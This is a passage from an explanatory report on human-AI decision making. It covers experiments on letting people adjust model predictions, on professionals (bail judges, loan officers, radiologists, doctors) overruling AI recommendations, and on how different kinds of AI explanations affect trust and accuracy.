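predicted rentals = baseline + f₁(time of day) + f₂(temperature) + … + f₆(weather situation).

Each f is a pattern the model learned from past rentals, such as demand rising with temperature, and participants saw each one as a chart. The prediction is exactly the sum of these patterns' contributions, so the charts were a faithful explanation, meaning that they showed what actually produced the prediction.

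The effect of control was similar to that in the original experiments. When participants could not change the model's predictions, 51.1% chose to use the model, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles. With the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures exclude the free-editing group, which had no choice about using the model.

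Average errors also fell as participants gained control.

| Control over the model | Error with charts | Error without charts | Error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 137.0 | 128.3 |
| Adjustment by up to 50 bicycles | 105.8 | 113.4 | 109.5 |
| Free editing | 96.6 | 102.7 | 100.0 |

The difference between no control and either kind of control was statistically significant, but the difference between limited and free control was not. Even the most accurate group did worse than the model alone. Most of the gain from limited control probably came from more people using the model rather than from good adjustments. If the 51.1% who accepted the model unchanged had an average error of 80, the others must have averaged about 179. At those error rates, raising the share of users to 73.9% would by itself reduce the overall error to about 106, close to the observed 109.5.

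Of the 68 people who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues think that seeing the predictions helped people find and correct the model's mistakes. Luck may also have contributed, because small random changes to a good set of 20 predictions will sometimes improve it, while people starting from nothing will rarely do as well as the model.

Limited control reduced the average error by 15.8 bicycles for people who saw the charts and by 23.6 for those who did not, but the researchers could not distinguish this difference from chance. So there is no clear evidence that the charts helped people make better adjustments, which would have made the reduction larger, or that they made control unnecessary, which would have made it smaller. The researchers tested whether the charts changed the effect of control on errors, but not whether they changed its effect on people's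 choice of model.

The study was too small to be conclusive. Errors were slightly lower with the charts in all three groups, but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. Participants also saw the charts only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the charts showed general patterns instead of explaining a particular prediction. A better explanation might have had more effect. On this evidence, though, a bank should not expect its officers to accept a fixed score just because it has shown them how the system works.

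### When greater use does not mean better decisions

In the experiments so far, people with control made smaller errors because the alternative was their own unaided judgment, which was much worse than the model. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) removed the model's accuracy advantage. In the same maths-test task, 292 people in Zurich, mostly students, chose between the model's estimates and another person's. Sele and Chugunova selected estimates that differed by no more than two percentiles between the two sources, and told participants that both missed by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

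One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, and the other could edit them freely. The second group's role resembles what policymakers call a "human in the loop", a person who monitors an automated system and can correct it. Neither group learned during the experiment whether the estimates were right, because professionals often don't know either.

People who could not adjust the model's predictions chose to use it 66% of the time. The share was 7 percentage points higher among those who could. Those who could were also more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41), but their predictions were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4.

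Participants changed 63% of the estimates, but they did not change the worst ones more often or by more. They changed 60% of the worst quarter, which were at least 26 percentiles from the truth, and 64% of the rest. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for the worst quarter and 11.3 for the others. They had the same facts as the model and no way to tell which estimates were badly wrong.

A short calculation shows why control improved accuracy in the earlier experiments and reduced it here. Let m be the model's average error and h the error of whatever people use instead. Let p₀ be the share who use the model without control, p₁ the share who use it with control, and c the error that users add by editing it. Control reduces the overall error when

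(p₁ − p₀) × (h − m) > p₁ × c.

Letting people adjust a model's predictions improves accuracy overall if the benefit of more people using the model exceeds the damage their edits do. In Dietvorst and colleagues' second study, letting people adjust predictions by up to 10 percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 71%. In the second round of their third study, the average error was 24.50 percentiles for people who relied on their own predictions and 18.20 for those who used the model unchanged. The benefit is therefore 0.24 × 6.3, or about 1.5 percentiles. Because 71% of people would be using the model, their edits could raise its average error by up to 2.1 percentiles before cancelling that benefit.

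People who adjusted the model's predictions within the 10-percentile limit had an average error of 17.90, no worse than the model's own. People who edited freely averaged 20.25, about 2.1 more than the model, which would cancel almost all the benefit of wider use of the model. These comparisons are rough because participants had chosen their own methods, but they show why a limit can matter. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the alternative was as accurate as the model, so wider use of the model brought no gain in accuracy, and any harmful editing made the overall result worse.

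The left side is also zero at a bank where every officer already uses the system. Letting officers change its estimates then improves accuracy only if their changes are improvements, which is more likely when they know something the system doesn't. A tight limit on changes could prevent the most useful ones. If the system puts the baker's risk of default at 30% but the roadworks mean that it is really 10%, an officer who can change the estimate by at most 5 percentage points can only lower it to 25%. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large changes to an algorithm's forecasts reduced error, but their small changes did not help.

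### Control over how developers build the system

Process control has had less consistent effects. Cheng and Chouldechova repeated a test of outcome control and added two forms of process control, using participants recruited online through Mechanical Turk and Prolific. People were more willing to use the model when they could choose the algorithm used to train it, but not when they could change the model's inputs. People who had both outcome and process control were no more willing than those who had only one.

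Their replication of the earlier work only partly confirmed that outcome control reduces algorithm aversion. An earlier account of the project, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, discusses how hard it is to replicate experiments that use online crowdworkers. But Bohlen and colleagues found the effect again with a new task, so it does not depend on a single set of test scores. Its size may still vary with the participants. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies of the maths task, 32% of laboratory participants accepted a model they could not change, compared with 47% of online workers.

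None of these experiments was designed to recruit professionals, and Dietvorst and colleagues write that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative. The participants could lose only a small bonus and would not have to justify their forecasts to anyone.

*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) reports a study of process control with 74 doctors, nurses and paramedics, some still in training. All had experience of caring for diabetic patients, and most were in their twenties. They had ten minutes to improve a model that predicts type 2 diabetes from data such as blood glucose, body mass index and age.

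Half of the participants corrected the training data by hand. They could remove variables they considered irrelevant and set upper and lower limits to exclude implausible values. The other half reviewed corrections proposed by an automated system, such as ways of dealing with missing values, and chose which to apply. Both groups then retrained the model and could repeat the process as often as time allowed.

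Of the participants who corrected the data by hand, 84% made the model more accurate than it had been at the start, compared with 67% of those who used the automated corrections. Yet reported trust changed by almost the same amount in both groups, and neither change was significant. Within each group, participants who produced more accurate models did not report significantly more trust.

Participants' comments suggest why more control might not increase trust. Many valued being able to change the data, and one said that experimenting with it had helped them understand the predictions. But some worried about doing damage. "There is too much risk involved when dealing with medical data directly," one wrote. Professionals may not want this control if they know that a mistake could affect every future patient.

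The study doesn't contradict the finding that some control makes people more willing to use a model, because both groups had some control. It also measured trust with a questionnaire, and participants did not have to decide whether to use the model for a patient. With only 37 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest difference in trust.

### Why a little control may be enough

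In the second study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were almost as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by only 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10. This does not fit well with the idea that people want to correct the model's mistakes, which is where Dietvorst and colleagues began and which would make sense for a loan officer who knows things the system does not. Even if a participant moved every forecast by 2 percentiles in the right direction, the model's average error would fall only from 17.5 to about 15.5, so someone who expected to miss by 12 percentiles on their own should still have rejected it. The 2-percentile limit should have attracted only people who expected their own error to be between 15.5 and 17.5, and the 10-percentile limit should have attracted many more.

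But participants may not have reasoned so carefully. Each saw only one limit, so those who could adjust by two percentiles had no larger limit to compare it with. They may have assumed they could correct the model's mistakes and not worked out how little two percentiles would achieve. An experiment that showed the same people several limits could test this.

Bohlen and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that control over a forecast may make people feel that the result is theirs. This could explain why participants in Zurich had more confidence in predictions they had been able to edit, although those predictions were less accurate. Ownership less easily explains the choice in Dietvorst and colleagues' first two studies, because participants chose the model before they had changed anything and would have had to anticipate that feeling. It also doesn't obviously explain why people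 who had been able to adjust the model were later more willing to use it unchanged.

People may also want some say in a decision that affects them. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) describes automated decision-making as an exchange in which people give up control to get better outcomes. A little control may be enough to make that exchange acceptable, which would help explain why limiting adjustments to two percentiles worked about as well as limiting them to ten, and why people were as satisfied with limited adjustment as with free editing. Dietvorst and colleagues favour this interpretation.

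People seem to want a say over other people's forecasts as well as a model's. In a supplementary experiment with about 2,000 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants the model's forecasts and others the forecasts of an earlier participant. Being able to adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the other person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. The people in Zurich, who could not rely on themselves alone, preferred the model to another person even when they had no control over either. In the original experiments, people may have been reluctant to give up their own judgment, whether to a model or to another person.

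A general wish to have a say in the model does not fully explain Cheng and Chouldechova's results. People became more willing to use the model when they could choose the training algorithm, but not when they could choose the inputs, even though choosing inputs also gives them a say and is arguably easier for an ordinary person to understand.

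## What happens to accuracy when professionals overrule the AI

Unlike most people in the experiments on control, a loan officer may have information that the system lacks, such as the roadworks outside the baker's shop. Whether her overrides make the bank's decisions more accurate depends on how often they are right.

### The arithmetic of an override

An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. When the decision is yes or no, every override either corrects a mistake or introduces one. If a professional makes N overrides and is right in a share q of them, the number of correct decisions changes by

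qN − (1 − q)N = (2q − 1)N.

Suppose the bank's system is right about 850 of 1,000 applications, and the officer overrules it 100 times.

| Share of overrides that are right (q) | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 85 | 78% |
| 35% | 35 | 65 | 82% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 85% |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 87% |

An officer who overrode the system on randomly chosen applications would be right 15% of the time, because the system is wrong about 15% of them. If 35% of her overrides are right, she is more than twice as good as chance at finding the system's mistakes, but she still lowers its accuracy. She could name 35 applicants about whom she was right and the system was wrong, so she might well believe that her overrides help.

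Overruling the system at every disagreement does not help either. If the officer is right about 80% of applicants on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's, the two will disagree on 290 of the 1,000 applications. She will be right in 120 of those, or 41%, so overruling the system every time lowers accuracy from its 85% to her 80%. To beat the system, she has to identify the disagreements in which she has good reason to think she is right.

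Private information, such as the roadworks, can give her that reason and raise q above one half. But she may also react to things that feel important but don't predict default, such as how nervous the applicant seemed. If she does, or if her judgment varies with how tired she is, q can fall below one half.

A more accurate system is also harder to improve on by overruling it. In the last row of the table, the officer catches 60 of the system's 150 mistakes (40%) and wrongly overrules 40 of its 850 correct recommendations (about 5%). If she had the same rates with a system that was 95% accurate, she would correct 20 mistakes and introduce about 45, and accuracy would fall to 92.5%.

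The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. If a default costs the bank €40,000 and a repaid loan earns it €8,000, an officer who lends against the system's advice must be right more than five times in six for the bank to gain. An officer who refuses a loan the system recommended only has to be right more than one time in six.

### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured the effect of overrides in 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. It recommended detention for the riskiest 16%, but the judges could overrule it. They overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

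A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may be accepting more risk, not predicting it less well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those 80 with the rate among the 80 whom the algorithm scored as safest. Because the number of releases is fixed, a judge who releases someone the algorithm would have detained must also detain someone it would have released. This swap lowers misconduct only if the person the judge detains is the riskier of the two.

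Judges had detained some of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, so researchers could not observe how those defendants would have behaved if released. This is known as the selective labels problem. Angelova and colleagues got around it by using the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges largely by chance. Judges on similar shifts therefore saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone whose risk score was below a given level. The behavior of the defendants they released shows approximately how all defendants below that level would have behaved if released.

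For each such group, the researchers plotted every judge's misconduct rate against the share of the group that the judge had released. They fitted a straight line and read off the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100%. The result was 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. The method depends on the line being roughly right, but without using the chance assignment of judges, the researchers could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

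Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. This is above the estimated rate for all defendants, so the judges released a slightly riskier group than random selection would have. Following the algorithm at the same release rates would have lowered the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% (with a standard error of 14 points) did worse than random selection. Using a more cautious method that extrapolated less, they still estimate that at least 87% did worse than the algorithm.

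The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck does not seem to explain this, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half.

The better judges did not overrule the algorithm less often than the others, and they had no more experience. The only background characteristic linked to performance was previous work in the police; judges who had done it were less likely to be in the better group. Both groups also treated the facts that the algorithm used, such as whether a defendant was on probation, similarly. Private information is therefore the most likely explanation for the difference in performance.

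For each group of judges, the researchers built a model that used only the facts available to the algorithm to predict whom the judges would release. The better judges outperformed their model, so whatever else they were responding to was useful. The other judges did worse than theirs and would have made better decisions by applying their usual rules to those facts alone.

The records show some of what misled the weaker judges. They were less likely to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whose files contained a warning from court staff, which did predict misconduct. They also overreacted to unrelated news. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while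 the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

Other goals do not seem to explain why some judges looked unskilled. By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. A concern for racial fairness does not explain the lower accuracy either, since judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants of equal risk.

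### Loan officers

The judges usually made up their minds from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Loan officers often speak to the applicant at length, so they have more opportunity to learn information the system lacks.

In *The Power of Disagreement*, by Wang, Zhang and Lu, loan evaluators first decided on each application alone, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. Some evaluators had more information about applicants than others, and some also saw the algorithm's reasons. The final decisions were more accurate than those either the evaluators or the algorithm made alone. Lu's research summary, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, adds that showing the reasons increased this gain in accuracy when evaluators had plenty of information and reduced it when they had little.

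The experiment varied what the evaluators could see, not how sceptical they were told to be. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Arizona State University's interview with Lu, nevertheless presents the result as a benefit of encouraging officers to question AI. Lu says there that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gain came from a fairly small number of corrections. Evaluators did best when they overruled the algorithm because its reasons seemed to contradict one another, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. The main improvement over the algorithm was that evaluators refused fewer good borrowers, without a significant rise in loans that went bad.

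Another experiment Lu describes did try to change the officers' attitude, by presenting them as the main authority in the decision. They examined the information more deeply and felt more responsible. Lu writes in the summary that their decisions were no worse as a result, but does not claim that they improved.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) followed loan officers in their ordinary work at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company relied on officers until 2020 and then on AI alone. It brought officers back in 2023, partly to lend to businesses where it expected soft information to matter more. Soft information means details that are hard to enter in a database, such as a credible explanation for a bad year. For each application, the AI recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. An officer then talks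 to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

In 2024, 24 loan officers approved 18,490 loans that made an average profit of 13,153 yuan each. This was slightly more than the 12,109 yuan per loan that researchers estimated the company would have made by following the AI. But the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

Officers added more value when their notes contained soft information, such as comments on the applicant's business prospects, support from family, or the reason for a lawsuit or an odd cash flow. They added less when they came from the same town as the applicant, or when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues and were under pressure to catch up. They also did worse at the busiest hours and around national holidays, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign of tiredness. Officers who requested financial records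 that the AI had already analysed also tended to do worse. One officer told the researchers that ten years of experience gave officers better judgment than the model.

In mid-2024, the company began to consider the quality of approved loans when evaluating officers. Soft information then became more valuable, and hometown ties and sales pressure did less harm, but tiredness and distrust of the AI did more. Holding officers responsible for results may stop them from doing favours, but it does not make them better at judging when the AI is wrong.

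The average gain in this study is less certain than it appears, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the AI's terms. Miao Liu (2026), who discussed the paper at a conference, objects most strongly to the assumption that a borrower is equally likely to default under either set of terms. Suppose the AI recommends lending 100,000 yuan, the officer lends 160,000, and the borrower cannot keep up the payments. The calculation assumes that the smaller loan would have failed too, so it leaves out much of the damage the officer did. Officers' loans were also 27% larger on average, and larger loans earn more interest if borrowers repay. Some of the officers' apparent advantage could therefore come from lending more rather than judging better.

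Liu also points out that the data contain only loans that an officer approved. If officers refused good borrowers whom the AI had recommended, the data omit those mistakes. Chen and colleagues anticipate this objection and say that officers rarely refuse such applicants, but they have no records to show it.

Two other studies support the idea that people can add information to a credit model. *Second Opinions* uses data from the online lender LendingClub, which selects some borrowers at random for a human check. Among borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, the reviewers' changes to the interest rate predicted who would default, even after accounting for the AI's prediction. Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta with companies that sell goods on credit and use an automated system. Companies given more freedom to depart from the system reduced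 their credit risk more.

### Radiologists and the patient's history

Doctors also have information that an AI tool may lack. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray might be pus or blood, and knowing whether the patient has had a persistent cough helps a doctor tell which. A tool that analyzes only the image cannot take the cough into account.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists examined past chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some images with no added information, some with an AI tool's predictions, some with the patient's history, and some with both. They estimated the probability of each disease and said whether they would treat the patient or investigate further. The researchers compared their answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists,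 because many of these diseases have no definitive test.

The radiologists were more accurate when they had the patient's history, but on average the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy. This was despite the AI alone being more accurate than 78% of them, and despite their moving their estimates towards its predictions. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own answer and hurt those who were sure.

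Extra information should not make a rational person less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly. Agarwal and colleagues describe how with a formula for odds, which are the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In simplified form,

log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence).

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is when the disease is present than when it is absent. A perfect reasoner calculates this strength after allowing for what she has already seen in the image, then gives full weight to both the AI's evidence and her own opinion (b = d = 1). The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion (b was smaller than d). They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the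 same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 70% chance that a patient has a disease, which is odds of 7 to 3. The AI then makes a prediction that is three times as likely for patients with the disease as for those without it. If the prediction reflects something she missed, she should triple the odds to 7 to 1, which raises her estimate to 87.5%. If she gives full weight to her own assessment (d = 1) but only half weight to the AI's prediction (b = 0.5), she raises it to about 80%, which is too low but better than staying at 70%. If the prediction instead reflects only a shadow she has already taken into account, she should stay at 70%. With the same weights, she still moves to about 80%, so the AI makes her estimate worse.

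Giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its value but does no harm by itself, whereas counting the same evidence twice can. The Danish doctors double-counted the dipstick when the AI result was based on it.

Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital would do best to send most cases either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone. If radiologists combined the information correctly, the hospital would do best to send many more cases to a radiologist with the AI. The calculation assumes that radiologists' habits are fixed, so teaching them to recognise shared evidence could change the result.

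Showing doctors an AI prediction may also make them worse at using the patient's history, which was supposed to be their advantage. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports another experiment in which radiologists examined chest X-rays with or without AI predictions and the patient's history. Without the AI, the history improved their assessments most in the cases where it was most informative. When they also saw the AI's prediction, the pattern reversed, and their assessments in those same cases moved further from those of a fully informed expert.

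If the AI extracts more from the image, the doctor has less left to learn from the patient's history, so some decline in the history's value is reasonable. But the decline was about 2.6 times as large as this would justify. The radiologists were as active as before, but they paid less attention to the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction. This happened in all but the most skilled groups.

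This is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists give the AI too little weight, because a doctor can move too little towards the AI's prediction and also stop looking for the facts that would show when it is wrong. If a hospital only urged its radiologists to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, it would correct one of these errors but risk worsening the other.

### Failing to overrule

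A professional can also override too rarely, leaving bad recommendations in place when q would have been high. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors everything they needed to discover that an AI was wrong. This is the study behind the press report about doctors who trusted AI over evidence.

In the first experiment, 105 doctors decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. After each decision, the doctor immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

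The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "high" and 56% of those labeled "low". At the end, they rated how well it worked on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the 70% recovery rate with the drug minus the 20% rate without it. The doctors' average ratings were 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. Many patients in the "low" group went without an effective drug because of a label that the results contradicted.

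In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group. The correct rating was now 0, but the doctors' average ratings were 67.6 and 47.2.

Following the labels made the mistake harder to discover. A doctor who treated 78% of the 30 patients in the "high" group would have seen about 16 of them recover after taking the drug, and would have left only six or seven untreated. In the "low" group, she would have seen about eight recoveries after treatment. If she counted only recoveries, she would conclude that the drug worked, and worked better for the "high" group. To discover that it was useless, she had to compare the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients, which meant leaving enough patients untreated. Vinas and colleagues found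 that doctors who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it as more effective.

The doctors in the first experiment also said how reliable they thought the AI was, but their answers did not predict how often they gave the drug. A hospital that surveyed its doctors to find those who trust a tool too much could therefore miss the ones who follow it most closely.

The experiments were much simpler than medical practice. The doctors, recruited online, knew nothing about a patient except the label, and they were not told whether the AI had been tested. They may have assumed it had, as doctors normally would. They also saw the label before deciding. Xu, a researcher quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, reports that people, including doctors, defer more to an AI when they see its recommendation first. In Wang, Zhang and Lu's loan experiment, where people and the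 algorithm together did better than either alone, the evaluators decided before they saw the recommendation. That order may have helped, but the experiment did not test its effect.

Experts do not always follow an algorithm closely. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), a randomised field experiment on college admissions, found that arbitrary differences in an algorithm's predictions hardly affected the experts' decisions.

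Professionals may defer to AI more often as it improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled this problem and designed an experiment with 181 recruiters to test the model. In the model, people have less reason to stay attentive when an AI is more accurate, so they can get worse results working with a very good AI than with a mediocre one. An officer who reviews 1,000 applications with a 95% accurate system has only 50 mistakes to find, and she might understandably stop looking.

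### When the right to overrule is a safeguard

The officer's right to overrule the system protects the baker only if the officer has relevant facts that the system lacks and is willing to act on them. It protects applicants in general only if her overrides are also correct often enough. A bank cannot assume that they are, since most of the bail judges presumably also believed they had good reasons for theirs.

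The bank could try to measure q, but it would need about 194 overrides with known outcomes to distinguish an officer who is right in 60% of her overrides from one who is right in half, by the same statistical standards as before. At the bail judges' override rate of 18%, she would have to decide almost 1,100 cases, while the judges had about 610 each. Only overrides that led to a loan would count, because the others have no repayment outcome. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their figures for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify those judges.

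Comparing officers' reasons for overrides is more practical than comparing the officers themselves. If officers record why they departed from each recommendation, the bank can pool hundreds of overrides and see which kinds of reason are followed by repayment. Chen and colleagues did something similar with officers' notes. The results would still cover only the loans that officers approved, but they could show, for example, that explanations for a temporary fall in sales are useful and that personal impressions are not.

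Letting professionals overrule an AI can be useful even if it leaves accuracy unchanged. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large European savings bank, found that giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice did not make the advice worse. Customers were more likely to follow it than advice from the AI alone, and in that setting they were better off as a result. Their greater willingness to follow the advice helped them because the advice was good, and would have cost them money if it had been bad.

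Comfort can also keep people from noticing a loss of accuracy, as it did for the people in Zurich who could edit a model's estimates. A bank is in a similar position if it gives its officers the same facts as the system, never checks their overrides and cites their final say as proof of careful lending. So is a bank whose officers could overrule the system but never do, because they are busy or fear blame.

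Whether the officer should overrule the score and lend to the baker depends on her reasons. If she confirms that the roadworks ended in the spring and that his sales have recovered since, she has a reason to lend that the system could not have taken into account. If she lends because he made a good impression and she is two loans short of her monthly target, the bank would probably do better to follow the score.

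## How explanations affect trust and judgement

The loan officer could judge the baker's score better if she knew why the system gave it. The roadworks are a good reason to overrule a high-risk rating if it is based mainly on last year's dip in sales, but not if it is based mainly on his existing debts. An explanation, meaning any account of why the system made a prediction that is supplied with the prediction, could show her which is the case. It could also make the score more convincing without helping her tell whether it is right.

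### Five kinds of explanation

Some explanations apply only to images, so this example uses a photograph. Suppose a family doctor photographs a mole on a patient's arm, and an AI tool estimates an 80% chance of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

| Kind of explanation | What the doctor might see next to the 80% |
|---|---|
| Feature contributions | Recent growth of the mole: +40 points. Patient's age: +20 points |
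| Highlighted image regions | A heat map with the mole's ragged lower edge in red |
| Similar past cases | Photographs of four melanomas that look like this mole |
| Written reasons | A paragraph describing the mole as suspicious because of its uneven border and mixed colours |
| Displayed reasoning | A longer text that first considers a harmless mole, then weighs the border and the growth, and settles on melanoma |

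Feature contributions divide a prediction among the facts behind it. One common method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for sharing winnings fairly among players. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* describes SHAP as averaging how much a fact changes the prediction across every possible combination of the other facts. Suppose the tool would predict 20% for a patient it had no facts about, 50% if it had only the mole's growth, 30% if it had only the patient's age, and 80% if it had both. Growth adds 30 points when it comes first (from 20% to 50%) and 50 points when it comes second (from 30% to 80%), so its contribution is the average, 40. Age adds 10 points when it comes first and 30 when it comes second, so its contribution is 20. The two contributions add up to the full 60-point rise from 20% to 80%.

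A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the tool's prediction, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the ragged edge of a skin lesion is marked in red, the doctor still has to work out whether the tool responded to the edge's shape, its colour or a hair lying across it.

When an AI tool explains its prediction about a mole by showing similar cases, the doctor can compare them with the mole herself, but the selection may be one-sided. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested a tool that retrieved only images with the same label as its prediction. If the tool predicted melanoma, the doctor would see melanomas that resembled the mole, but no harmless moles that resembled it just as closely.

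Written reasons usually come from a language model, an AI that generates text. In Xu and colleagues' study, one system made the prediction and a separate language model then wrote reasons for it. Displayed reasoning is the text a language model generates while working towards its answer, although companies often show users a shortened version. Neither written reasons nor displayed reasoning necessarily reflects how the prediction was made.

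### What professionals ask for

Professionals say they want explanations. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them in intensive care or emergency medicine. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. In follow-up interviews, seven of 11 clinicians preferred a mock alert with a full explanation and a link to the evidence over a brief recommendation.

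The 79% figure reflects what clinicians believe about their own trust, and 61% of them had never used AI in clinical practice. It also doesn't measure accuracy, and a clinician who came to understand a poor tool should trust it less. The same share, 79%, agreed that overreliance on AI puts patients at risk.

*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of when clinicians would read an explanation. It reports interviews with 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. They tried a mock-up that showed three invented patients' risk of viral failure, which is when treatment no longer keeps the virus under control. It also showed how much each feature contributed to the prediction, as estimated by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a complex model's predictions for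 cases similar to the patient's.

Participants wanted explanations most when the AI's prediction differed from their own. One said they might open the explanation if the AI rated a patient as high-risk and they would have said moderate or low, but probably wouldn't if the ratings matched. Reading explanations only for disagreements saves time, and those are the cases where a professional most needs to know which side is wrong. But a clinician who does this will never examine the AI's reasons when both have made the same mistake.

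Some participants also wanted to know what to do for the patient. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no way to get around, he would fix that first. Feature contributions are a risky guide for such decisions, because they show which factors the prediction depended on, not what would happen if the clinician changed them. Lack of transport might raise the predicted risk mainly because it tends to accompany poverty, and arranging lifts would then reduce the patient's risk by less than half.

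In a study of 220 physicians reading chest X-rays with AI advice, *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) found that the type of explanation affected physicians' diagnostic performance and their trust in the AI, even when they were unaware of it. According to *AI Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, physicians may rely too much on an AI that points to a specific area of an X-ray. A hospital that chose an explanation format based on its doctors' preferences could therefore choose a poor one.

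### When users cannot judge the reasons

Xu and colleagues' experiments, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared how lay people and physicians respond to explanations. In the first, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, assessing every photograph both with and without an AI's help. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or written reasons.

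The AI's help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The gains and losses depended on the explanation.

| What came with the prediction | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
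| Written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Written reasons made people more inclined to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. They still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was usually right. To see how much this depends on the AI, let a be its accuracy, g the points that an explanation adds when the AI is right, and l the points that it costs when the AI is wrong. The explanation improves overall accuracy when

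a × g > (1 − a) × l.

Compared with the prediction alone, written reasons added 4.8 points when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). Because ten of the 12 predictions were correct, the average net gain was 2.9 points. If the two effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, written reasons would do more harm than good at accuracies below about 58%.

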